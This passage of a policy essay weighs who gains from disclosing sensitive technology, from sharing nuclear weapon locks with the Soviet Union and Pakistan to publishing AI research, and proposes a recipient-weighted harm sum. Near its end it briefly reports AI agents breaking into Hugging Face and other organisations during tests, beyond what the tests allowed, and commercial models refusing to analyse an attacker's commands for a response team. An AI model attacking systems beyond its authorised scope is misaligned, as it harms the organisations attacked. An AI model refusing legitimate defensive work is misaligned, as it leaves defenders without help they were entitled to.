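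### Pakistan

American officials worried that extremists might get hold of a nuclear weapon in Pakistan, which had tested such weapons in 1998 but was not a rival of the United States in the same sense. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Denies Talks With Pakistan on Nuclear Security* (2001) shows how awkward the subject was. Two Pakistani officials had told the *New York Times* that September that American military and intelligence officials had talked with Pakistan's government about the security of its weapons and two power reactors. The Bush administration denied it.

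The United States did help in the following years. Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, puts the assistance at about $100 million in training and equipment, and says that American law and Pakistani sensitivities limited it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also raised a legal difficulty that did not arise with Russia or China. It counts Pakistan as a state without nuclear weapons, because Pakistan had not tested one before 1967, and it forbids the nuclear powers to help such a state acquire them. Lawyers can disagree about whether supplying locks for nuclear weapons counts as such help.

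Pakistan had its own reasons to be careful. A government that lets a foreign engineer near its warheads may reveal their location, and a lock supplied from abroad may contain a hidden way to disable the weapon. Neither worry applies to an idea that the recipient can develop for itself, which is another reason the 1962 disclosure was so much easier.

### Whether safety information reveals the weapon

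The most obvious objection to sharing safety technology is that the recipient may learn something about weapon design. An engineer who knows what a safety device prevents can sometimes work out how the weapon would behave without it. An adversary who knows how a lock works may also look for ways around it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) raises a similar concern about AI safety methods, and suggests that risk management protocols or incident reporting may be safer subjects than technical ones.

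Supporters of sharing reply that the sender can choose how much detail to give. It can describe the purpose of a device and let the recipient design its own, as McNaughton did, or it can demonstrate methods on civilian material, as the laboratories did with China. Much of the help to Russia consisted of fences, containers and inventories, which reveal very little about a warhead.

The record supports this reply only for the easier cases. Nobody has shown that Soviet designers learned anything about American warheads from McNaughton's speech, but the speech contained little for them to learn. The accusations against China in 1999 were mainly about espionage, so they do not establish that the safety programme leaked designs. The United States mostly refused to share the devices that might have revealed more. The cases in which officials agreed to share therefore cannot show whether they were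 right to refuse the others or greatly exaggerated the danger.

### Whether locks make deployment easier

The other objection is that a government with safer weapons may deploy more of them. If Soviet leaders kept warheads away from their missiles because they did not trust their own officers, a good lock could persuade them to mount the warheads. Soviet forces would then be better prepared to fire deliberately, even though accidental firing would be less likely. The Joint Chiefs had complained that locks would make American weapons less ready. Both worries can be right, because a lock may slightly delay the use of each weapon while making leaders comfortable with deploying many more.

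A simple calculation shows how much extra deployment it would take to cancel the benefit. Suppose that the risk of unauthorised use is proportional to the number of deployed weapons. If locks remove a fraction e of the risk from each weapon, and the government responds by increasing the number deployed by a fraction d, the total risk still falls as long as

d < e / (1 − e).

If locks halved each weapon's risk of unauthorised use, the number of deployed weapons would have to double to cancel the benefit, and if they cut the risk by 80 per cent, it would have to rise fivefold. These percentages are invented, and the calculation covers only unauthorised use. Locks would not stop a leader who has the codes from launching after misreading a warning, and that danger grows with every weapon that is ready to fire.

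The American experience gives the objection some support. Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO because he doubted that anyone controlled them properly. After he approved the locks, he could send more, and by the late 1960s the United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe. It might have sent most of them anyway, since NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army, but the locks removed one of the better arguments against sending more.

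The Soviet evidence is harder to interpret. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, the Soviets raised their alert level during the Cuban crisis, but not as high as the Americans did, and neither side ever went to such high levels again. This is weak evidence against the fear that locks would encourage fuller Soviet alerts, because there was never another crisis quite like Cuba to test it seriously. In peacetime, the Soviet force of long-range missiles grew from a few dozen in 1962 to more than a thousand by 1970, but the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States and would surely have built most of them even without locks.

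The objection is probably strongest for Pakistan, which reportedly kept its warheads apart from its missiles and aircraft. Separation protects against unauthorised use without any sophisticated technology, and it also slows down a deliberate attack. If locks persuaded the army to store its weapons assembled, Pakistan would lose that delay and be protected only against unauthorised use. Lewis judged in 2010 that the arsenal was "largely safe and secure during peacetime". In a crisis with India, however, the army might disperse its weapons whether or not they had locks, and then the locks would be very useful. The value of the help therefore depends on how the recipient would behave in a crisis without it, which outsiders can only guess.

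### The recipient the sender most wants to reach

When Strauss opposed sending isotopes abroad, he assumed that the case for withholding something was stronger when the recipient was less trustworthy. For permissive action links, which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use, a less trustworthy recipient strengthens the case for sharing. The United States had more to gain from a lock on a Soviet missile than from one on a British bomb, because a government that already controls its weapons well gains little from learning about locks, while a careless one might avoid a catastrophe that would also hurt the sender.

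A careless government is also less likely to install a lock after hearing about it, so the sender most wants to reach one that has been careless but is willing to change. American officials could not be sure in 1962 that this described the Soviet Union, whose leaders had never much trusted their generals. The United States itself had left bombs guarded by lone sentries in 1960. But if McNaughton misjudged how careless the Soviets were, the mistake did the United States almost no harm, because a careful government could do no more damage with his speech than a careless one.

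## How to weight a disclosure by who receives it

When the Atomic Energy Commissioners argued over sending one millicurie of radioactive iron to Norway, Lewis Strauss worried about who might end up with it, while Robert Oppenheimer considered only what anybody could do with it. A sender needs to consider both. A disclosure adds no harm if a hostile recipient learns nothing useful from it, and it may add none even when a careful recipient learns a great deal. A simple way to combine the two factors is to multiply, for each recipient, the chance that they would do harm by how much the disclosure would help them do it, and then add up the results.

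### The recipient-weighted sum

The sender estimates two numbers for each recipient. One is the counterfactual time gained, g, in months. The other is the recipient weight, w, which is the expected harm of that recipient reaching a capability one month sooner. With n recipients, the expected harm of the disclosure is

H = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ.

The unit of harm is arbitrary, so a sender can give one recipient a weight of 1 and set the others relative to it. Each weight has to cover accidents, deliberate attacks and rivals' responses. The weight is negative if the world is safer when the recipient gets the technology sooner, as American officials believed about Soviet locks on nuclear weapons.

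This is a way of organising judgments, not an established formula. It leaves out the benefits to science and public debate that Smyth and Conant wanted from publication, so the sender still has to weigh H against them.

### Three developers and one paper

Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to publish a paper on training models more efficiently, and three competitors would read it. The first would gain one month, the second two and the third four. The first has a weight of 1, and the other two each have a weight of 3 because they are less cautious. The weighted total is 1 + 6 + 12 = 19 months. These figures are invented.

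The sender then learns that the third competitor has been working on the same problem and has a 75 per cent chance of getting the result just as soon without the disclosure. The disclosure therefore saves that competitor four months in only a quarter of cases, so its expected gain falls to one month and the total falls to 10. Later the sender finds that the second competitor is as careful as the first, so it lowers the second competitor's weight from 3 to 1, and the total falls to 6.

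| Competitor | First estimate | After counting other routes | After correcting the second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Second | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Third | 4 × 3 = 12 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Total | 19 | 10 | 6 |

If the other benefits of publishing are worth 8 on the same scale, the sender should withhold the paper given either of the first two totals and publish it given the last.

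The timing of the alternative matters as well as its probability. If the third competitor would have reached its own result two months after the paper, it would still gain two months from the paper in those cases. Its expected gain would be 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5 months, and the second total would be 14.5 instead of 10.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In 2019 the AI company OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually helps people fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubted that the same was true of AI, and listed factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Shapiro and Siegel (2010) had asked a similar question about information useful to terrorists, in *Is this Paper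 Dangerous?*

How much an attacker gains depends on two of the factors: whether it would have had the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, and whether it can absorb and apply what it reads. Attackers gain most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can use a result but could not have found it themselves. This zone differs for each part of a publication. The central idea helps a strong laboratory that had nearly reached it, the code helps weaker groups, and the trained model helps people who could not afford to train one. A sender can therefore lower H by leaving out some of these parts.

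The remaining factors concern defenders: how many people would work on a solution, whether one exists, and how hard it is to spread. These determine how far below zero a defender's weight can go in the sum. A software company can often repair millions of computers with an automatic update, but no update can remove people's habit of trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which criminals exploited when they used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that a significant fraction of AI publications would harm security more than they help it.

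Shevlane and Dafoe's framework sorts recipients into attackers and defenders, which does not always work. They point out that publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan to threaten each other's cities and done very little to protect either. The weighted sum doesn't need this sorting, and gives each country a positive weight. It also suits recipients who are careless rather than hostile, whom Shevlane and Dafoe discuss only in an appendix.

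Shevlane and Dafoe would object to part of the discount in the worked example. They exclude the argument, often made by researchers, that a publication does little harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. On their view, the third competitor's 75 per cent chance counts towards the discount if it comes from its own work or from theft. If it comes from a fourth laboratory that is about to publish, the total stays at 19.

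Joliot published in 1939 partly because he expected rivals to do so first, which shows why some people want to exclude the argument that others will publish anyway. But that argument is sometimes true, and a sender who ignores it will overestimate one paper's effect. It seems best to count other people's publications when estimating the effect of a single paper, and to leave them out when choosing a rule that other laboratories may follow.

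*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) comes closer to the sum by modeling whether to release an AI model for anyone to download. In the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so without a release it waits 1/λ years on average. A release that gives the group immediate access saves it that wait. With Commey's illustrative rates, sophisticated adversaries would gain about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43. If a year of access let defenders prevent as much harm as it let adversaries cause, release would be slightly beneficial.

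Commey does not conclude that release is better. Casual attackers might gain the most, because they have almost no other source. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so he adds a separate penalty to the simple sum. But he also describes a case in which restrictions hindered defenders. In July 2026, after an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, and the response team had to use a model it ran itself.

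### When the result is a safety method

Suppose instead that the paper describes a method for keeping AI systems under control. The third competitor takes serious risks but would use the method, so its weight changes from 3 to −3. With the original gains and the other weights unchanged, the total is 1 + 6 − 12 = −5, so publishing reduces expected harm. After the same two corrections, the total is 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. Publishing is now less useful because the third competitor would probably have got the method anyway, which also made the first paper less dangerous.

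The other two weights can stay positive because a safety method may also make AI systems more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. They warn that joint safety research could advance AI capabilities everywhere, or help a rival more than the leader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a similar concern that AI tools for defence may also speed up attacks.

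A method can also do harm because of how people respond to it. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that human feedback may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing models they would otherwise have held back. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents a model in which companies trade safety against performance. Companies that hold back for safety may respond to a safety advance by building riskier systems, which can cancel the benefit. Companies that care little about safety already build the most capable systems they can, so the advance only makes them safer.

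This supports giving the negative weight to the least careful competitor. It gives weaker support for the positive weights, because risk compensation raises total risk above its previous level only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely. Unless the method itself adds capability, the first two weights should probably be close to zero or slightly negative.

### How the route changes the numbers

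A public paper can reach anyone, including readers the sender never thought of. Private sharing lets the sender choose the recipient, but the recipient may pass the information on or lose it to a spy. Suppose the developer shows the original efficiency paper only to the first competitor, with a 20 per cent chance that it leaks to the other two at once. The direct harm is 1 and the expected harm from the leak is 0.2 × 18 = 3.6. The total of 4.6 is far below the 19 from publication, but most of it comes from competitors the developer did not choose.

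A sender can easily underestimate the chance of a leak, because one that has caught no spies may be bad at catching them. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein 2015) notes that Groves's security staff listened to telephone calls and read letters, yet caught no spies at Los Alamos.

Showing defenders a result early helps only if they act on it in time. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average to deploy a protection and adversaries need three months to find a substitute. Even if the sender never published, the defenders would be ready first only one time in nine.

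Publication adds less harm when a recipient has already stolen some of the information. Merkulov (1944), in *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, reported that Soviet intelligence had received important data in 1942 and 1943 on the start of American uranium work, well before the Smyth Report. But the sender seldom knows about the theft, and it doesn't reduce what other readers gain.

A recipient may gain nothing from information if it lacks something needed to use it. A shortage of uranium may have had this effect on part of what the spies supplied. Political support can also be scarce. In 1944 Kurchatov had reports on the Western project but, according to the Wilson Center, was still pleading with Beria for more backing. AI developers are most likely to be short of computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes how more efficient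 training lets the biggest spender reach a new capability first, while smaller developers have to wait for further improvements. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), developers with the most computing power also gain far more from better algorithms. The same disclosure might therefore save a competitor with ample computing power four months but save no time for one with little.

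Withholding can also do harm, because rivals can infer from a visible silence where to look, as Flerov did. Suppose secrecy convinces the third competitor that the problem is worth attacking, and it therefore gets the result half a month sooner. Withholding then does 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units of harm, and the sender should compare 19 with 1.5 instead of zero.

Secrecy also affects how hard rivals race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* presents a model in which states that learn about each other's capabilities compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but more if they are close. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which firms find it harder to keep to a safe pace when they cannot see each other's capabilities. The simple sum includes these effects only if the sender includes them in the weights.

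### Objections to weighting by recipient

People who judge whom to trust have often been wrong. The British cleared Klaus Fuchs and the Americans accepted their judgment, while Strauss searched for communists among the Norwegian recipients of radioactive iron. The best approach is to rely on trust as little as possible. A sender can first estimate how much time the disclosure would save the recipient. If the answer is close to zero, the sender doesn't need to judge whether the recipient is trustworthy. It can also treat every trusted recipient as a possible route to others.

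A recipient's circumstances may also predict its behaviour better than its character does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' attitudes to risk did not predict who chose unsafe development. Their choices depended more on their position in the race and what their rivals did. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's mathematical model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives a related result. If two states are bitter rivals and the trailing state is fairly close, it cuts corners to get ahead, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. If the two are only moderately hostile, the trailing state does not use the risky technology until it has caught up.

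A one-month gain can therefore have a negative weight in one rivalry and a positive weight in another. A sender should estimate each weight based on the recipient's position after the disclosure. That makes the sum harder to use, because one competitor's gain can change how another behaves.

Recipients can also change over the decades, and published information cannot be withdrawn. India promised in 1956 to use its reactor peacefully and exploded a device in 1974. But if a disclosure brings a capability forward from 1970 to 1968, the recipient would have had it from 1970 anyway, so the weight mainly has to reflect its expected conduct in those two years. The sender needs a long forecast only if the recipient would otherwise have taken many more years to gain the capability, or never gained it. This reasoning is weaker when an early start leads to a larger arsenal.

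An agreement can sometimes change how much weight to give a disclosure to a particular recipient. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager study pacts in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it.

Senders are also likely to favour their own side. American officials spent much of 1945 discussing what other governments might do with atomic bombs, though only their own government had used them. Companies can also be biased by commercial interests. Commey points out that restricting a model protects a developer's revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer, and that a developer may release one too freely to undercut a competitor. The sender can at least write down the weight it gives each party and ask someone with different interests to do the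 same. If both sets of weights lead to the same answer, the bias hardly matters. If the answer changes when the sender gives itself the same weight as its rivals, its case for secrecy depends on trusting itself more than them.

The hardest objection is that the numbers may be too uncertain to rank the options. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Keeping the model under the developer's control was the best policy in 7.7 per cent of combinations when he used narrow ranges for the values, and in 32.3 per cent when he used wider ones. He lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long capable adversaries need to find a substitute. American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb differed by decades, even though Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes policymakers, officers and scientists as obsessed with the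 question.

A sender often needs to know only whether a weight is above or below the value that would change the decision. After both corrections, the efficiency paper does 3 units of harm through the first two competitors, plus the third competitor's weight times one month. With benefits of 8, the sender should publish unless that weight is above 5. If nobody who knows the third competitor would put it above 4, the uncertainty does not affect the decision. If serious estimates run from 1 to 10, the sender cannot decide from this calculation, and would do better to find out how the third competitor runs its systems than to refine the other two weights.

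## AI research: who receives it and by which routes

To account for who would receive an AI result, a developer has to estimate how much time it would save each recipient, how else they could get it, and how carefully they would use it. Researchers have measured how far some developers trail others, but they know much less about why, and even less about how careful each developer is.

### A safety method that made better products

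Research spillover happens when others use a research result for something beyond its original purpose. The best-known example in AI safety is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described it in a 2017 paper, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". They wanted to give a machine a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked closer to the goal. The researchers trained a second model to predict these choices, and the robot learned from rewards based on the predictions. It took about 900 comparisons to teach the robot a backflip.

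OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, which wrote fluently but often ignored what users asked for. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, although the new model was less than a hundredth of the size. The smaller model also made fewer false statements, so the method had improved safety as well as usefulness. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT later that year.

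Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing that developers would soon have found something similar and that holding it back would have hidden what the models could already do, which might have made later progress more sudden. He is probably right that others would have found it, because the idea is fairly simple. But he was judging his own research, and nobody knows whether others would have taken two more months or two more years.

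The gain also depended on the reader. Leading laboratories benefited first because they had large models and could pay people to rate answers. A fast follower (a developer that reaches a capability soon after the leader, partly by using the leader's results) could copy the method once it had a good enough model. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, found a cheaper way. In March 2023 Stanford researchers trained a small Meta model on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model, for less than $600. They got much of the behaviour without paying anyone to rate answers. A state can benefit through its own companies or by downloading an open-weight model.

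### How far behind the followers are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

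The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber tasks, such as breaking into simulated networks. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Three months later Epoch AI published its own cyber estimate for a newer model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists this estimate with its earlier work.

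| Source and date | What it tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

These figures could be too low. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the post also warns that the outside companies hosting open models for private tests may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. The newsletter Interconnects notes that Epoch's index uses simple, standard set-ups rather than the coding tools that developers train their models to use. The industry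 analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow fast.

The lag also measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, which can differ from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, draws this distinction. For example, if a follower is 8 points behind and gains 1.5 points a month (an invented rate), it will need more than five months to reach the leader's present score, even if the leader was at the follower's score only four months ago.

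None of these numbers measures how much publication helped. If a follower is L months behind, and would have been L₀ months behind without the leader's papers, the papers saved it L₀ − L months. The tests measure only L, so they would show the same four-month lag whether the papers had saved one month or a year. Release dates are also a problem, because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it.

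Indirect evidence makes it unlikely that the leading companies' own papers were the main thing keeping followers close. In March 2023 OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how it was trained, citing competition and safety. Other leading companies also became more secretive. In late 2024 Epoch AI still put open models about a year behind, on a different measure, so the gap seems to have shrunk while the leaders were publishing less. Papers may still matter a lot, because DeepSeek and other open-weight developers describe their methods in detail and can read each other's work.

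The followers caught up while using far less computing than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In the data behind its May estimate, Epoch AI gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released less than six months later, scored 148 with about an eleventh of the estimated training computation. Epoch AI marks its computation figure for GPT-5 as speculative, but even if that figure is off by half, Kimi K2.5 did nearly as well with far less. Its developer must have had better methods, help from other developers' models, or both.

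### Papers, people, theft and copied answers

A paper describes what worked, and sometimes how well, but usually leaves out what failed. Finding out what fails can be most of the work behind a result. The Smyth Report saved its readers some of that work by describing which plants the Americans had built.

People who change jobs take their knowledge of failed experiments with them. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer can leave one laboratory and start at another within days. She may not take documents or trade secrets, but she cannot be made to forget what didn't work. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had reasons to exaggerate, and Meta was buying talent as well as knowledge, but companies do not offer anything close to that for what they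 can read in a journal. It can be hard to tell a staff move from a theft. In August 2025 another developer, xAI, sued a former engineer, alleging that the engineer had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI.

Information also spreads through theft. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department said he had copied thousands of pages while secretly working with companies in China. The pages were mainly about the chips and software in Google's data centres, the kind of engineering that General Groves had thought more important to protect than physics. The case is weak evidence of how common theft is, because undetected thefts never reach court.

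The route that developers complained about most in 2025 and 2026 was distillation, in which a company sends a rival's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to learn how it reasons. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A US House committee had concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably used distillation to build its model.

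The accusers have a commercial interest, since Anthropic and Google sell the answers that others are copying. Their figures also measure traffic, not time saved, just as the weight of Fuchs's documents would not show how much sooner Stalin got the bomb. But the Stanford experiment showed that the method works at a small scale and costs little.

| Route | What the recipient gets | Effect of withholding a paper |
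|---|---|---|
| Papers | Ideas, and evidence that they work | Closes the route for that result |
| Staff moves | Know-how, including what failed | Little, and secrecy may make such staff more valuable |
| Theft | Code, designs or the trained model itself | None, unless the paper would have made theft unnecessary |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities, without the method | None, as long as customers can use the model |

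Several routes can supply the same information, so closing one may delay a follower very little. Fuchs and Hall, for example, both warned Moscow about plutonium. Unlike the other routes, distillation can start only after the leader gives outsiders access to its model. A company that releases its model later therefore delays the copying, but it also delays its own income.

### Evidence on developers' caution

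Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and the protections they promise at each level. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks incomplete but usable models for government rules. A framework mainly covers how a company will handle a model, and the company sets the thresholds itself and can change them. Mark and Scher also cite press reports from spring 2025 that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and that xAI had not delivered one it had promised.

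Independent assessments have a similar weakness. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, had a panel of experts grade seven companies. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI came second with a C. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control systems smarter than people. The panel relied on public documents and a voluntary survey of the companies. A careful company would therefore get a poor grade if it published little, and a company might do well by writing good policies even if it ignored them.

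The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic had disclosed in late July that since April its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The two companies had received the best grades a year earlier. Neither can reasonably give itself a low recipient weight just because it leads the field or writes more about safety than its rivals.

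That doesn't make the followers any safer. We know about these break-ins because somebody noticed and reported them, and a developer that monitors its agents less might have had worse ones without knowing. The incidents are a reason to raise the leaders' weights and leave everyone else's unchanged.

An open-weight developer's caution matters less than that of a company that keeps its model on its own computers. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, users can easily bypass an open model's safeguards because nobody controls access. Suppose a very careful company learns a new method from a paper and uses it in a model it releases openly. The weight given to that company as a recipient then has to account for everyone who might download the model, including people who would never have understood the paper.

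### Where AI differs from the bomb

In January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission inherited a government-funded programme, and almost everyone who knew its secrets had signed an agreement to keep them. Today, private companies do most advanced AI research. They employ people from many countries, some of whom could not get an American security clearance, and they need to show customers and investors what they have achieved.

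Secrecy about AI would also harm many more people. The reviewers who held back a paper on uranium alloys mostly inconvenienced reactor designers. A more efficient method for training AI models could help hospitals, banks and schools, which would all have to wait longer for it. By the calculation used earlier for the Tolman Committee, secrecy about AI would therefore probably begin to do more harm than good sooner than secrecy about atomic energy.

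AI differs most from nuclear technology in how easily it can be copied. A country that stole a bomb design still had to spend years mining uranium and building plants. A trained AI model is a file, and anyone who copies it gets the finished product. Running the copy takes hardware, but far less than the developer used to train the model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

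Many writers nevertheless compare computing hardware with fissile material. Advanced chips are physical objects, and very few companies make them, so governments can control who buys them. Hatz reports that even supporters see limits to the comparison. Chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would struggle to find hidden ones. People who use a released model can also skip the training that would have required most of the chips.

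Research needs less hardware than training does. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developing about half of these methods took less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Most people don't own that much hardware, but a university department could afford it, and Scher knows of no reliable way to detect such a small cluster.

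Groves's rule for the Smyth Report allowed the release of information that fifteen people could discover in a college laboratory within a year. Roughly half of the AI methods in that study might pass his test on the equipment needed, although someone would still have to think of them and try the ideas that failed. Others would fail it, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and only a company with tens of thousands of chips can find out which. Such results resemble the metallurgy of plutonium, which nobody could learn without some plutonium. A leading laboratory that wants to delay its rivals will probably gain more by hiding what happened in its largest training runs than by hiding a clever idea.

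### Proposals to classify or review AI research

Mark and Scher discuss a law that would let officials classify AI research, even when private people produce it, much as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI systems smarter than people. He and Mark think classification would be sound policy but admit it would be "on unsteady footing" legally.

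They found no existing law that would let an agency do this. American courts expect Congress to authorise such a large power clearly, so Congress would have to pass a new law. The First Amendment is the bigger obstacle, because it protects academic research as speech and probably protects commercial research too, perhaps less strongly. To stop a paper in advance, the government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It did so to Judge Warren's satisfaction in the *Progressive* case, but everyone in his courtroom already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do.

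Writing in September 2025, Mark and Scher thought nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The break-ins of 2026 would give a government lawyer more evidence, but it would still be very hard to persuade a judge that a particular paper on training methods would surely lead to a catastrophe.

Restrictions on releasing models look easier to defend in court than restrictions on publishing papers. Mark and Scher expect courts to give more protection to training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with each other, than to trained parameters, which no person can read. A licensing system for models could survive a legal challenge if it had clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal, and if the government had to justify each refusal. This legal difference suits the problem fairly well, because a trained model helps a weak recipient much more than a paper does.

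Speed would be a problem for either scheme. An American agency issuing a major rule may wait up to 90 days for a White House review, allow 30 to 60 days for public comment, and then wait up to 90 days for another review. These steps can take up to eight months, twice Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag, and that doesn't include the time to write the rule. Congress could exempt the agency from most of these steps, as Mark and Scher recommend.

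Enforcement would be harder than it was in 1946. In 2023 an American airman put secret military documents on the chat service Discord, and they spread widely before the FBI arrested him. Those documents came from a system with clearances and guards, which most AI laboratories don't have. A trial for leaking research might also force the government to reveal more of it.

An American law would not bind the Chinese companies that make most of the leading open-weight models. The Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar problem with gas centrifuges in 1960, when much of the recent research was European, and it decided to let American firms continue their work under security rules. Classification would be more useful if American AI developers were well ahead and their results were hard to rediscover, but their measured lead in general capability is a few months.

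Governments could instead ask researchers to submit papers for review before publication, as American physicists did voluntarily in 1940. Scher includes this among 28 ways to check that countries are obeying an international ban on certain AI research. Others include rewards for whistleblowers, software that screens a laboratory's code, and resident auditors like the inspectors at every American nuclear power station. He thinks tens of thousands of people do relevant research, few enough to monitor. He estimates that making the research a crime would cut the effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. Reviewing papers only catches people who want to publish, so it would do little about a company that uses its results without publishing them.

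Computer security experts have long objected to relying on secrecy at all. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace this objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captured the system. Hiding a flaw does not remove it, and outsiders who can study a system often find flaws that its makers missed. But Hall and colleagues do not want everything published at once. People who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately, wait for a repair and then publish.

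An October 2026 report listed by Epoch AI shows why it matters to wait until users have a repair before publishing details of a flaw. Firefox's developers publish the code of their security fixes before users receive the update. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Anyone who learned of a flaw this way could attack users who had not yet received the fix. AI laboratories could likewise wait for a repair before publishing a result that reveals a weakness in current models. Waiting doesn't help with a more efficient training method, because there is nothing to repair.

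Lawmakers have so far focused more on models and disclosure than on secret research. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put export controls on the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, but not on parameters that developers had already published. The next administration dropped the rule in May. A Senate bill of September 2025 would have made developers submit advanced models before release to the Energy Department, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar aims and also makes companies disclose more to the public.

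### Nuclear secrets inside a model

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson say that the existing Atomic Energy Act may well already apply to AI models that contain information about nuclear weapons. A model's explanation of how to build a bomb could be Restricted Data even if the model pieced it together from public sources. The government made the same argument about Howard Morland's magazine article.

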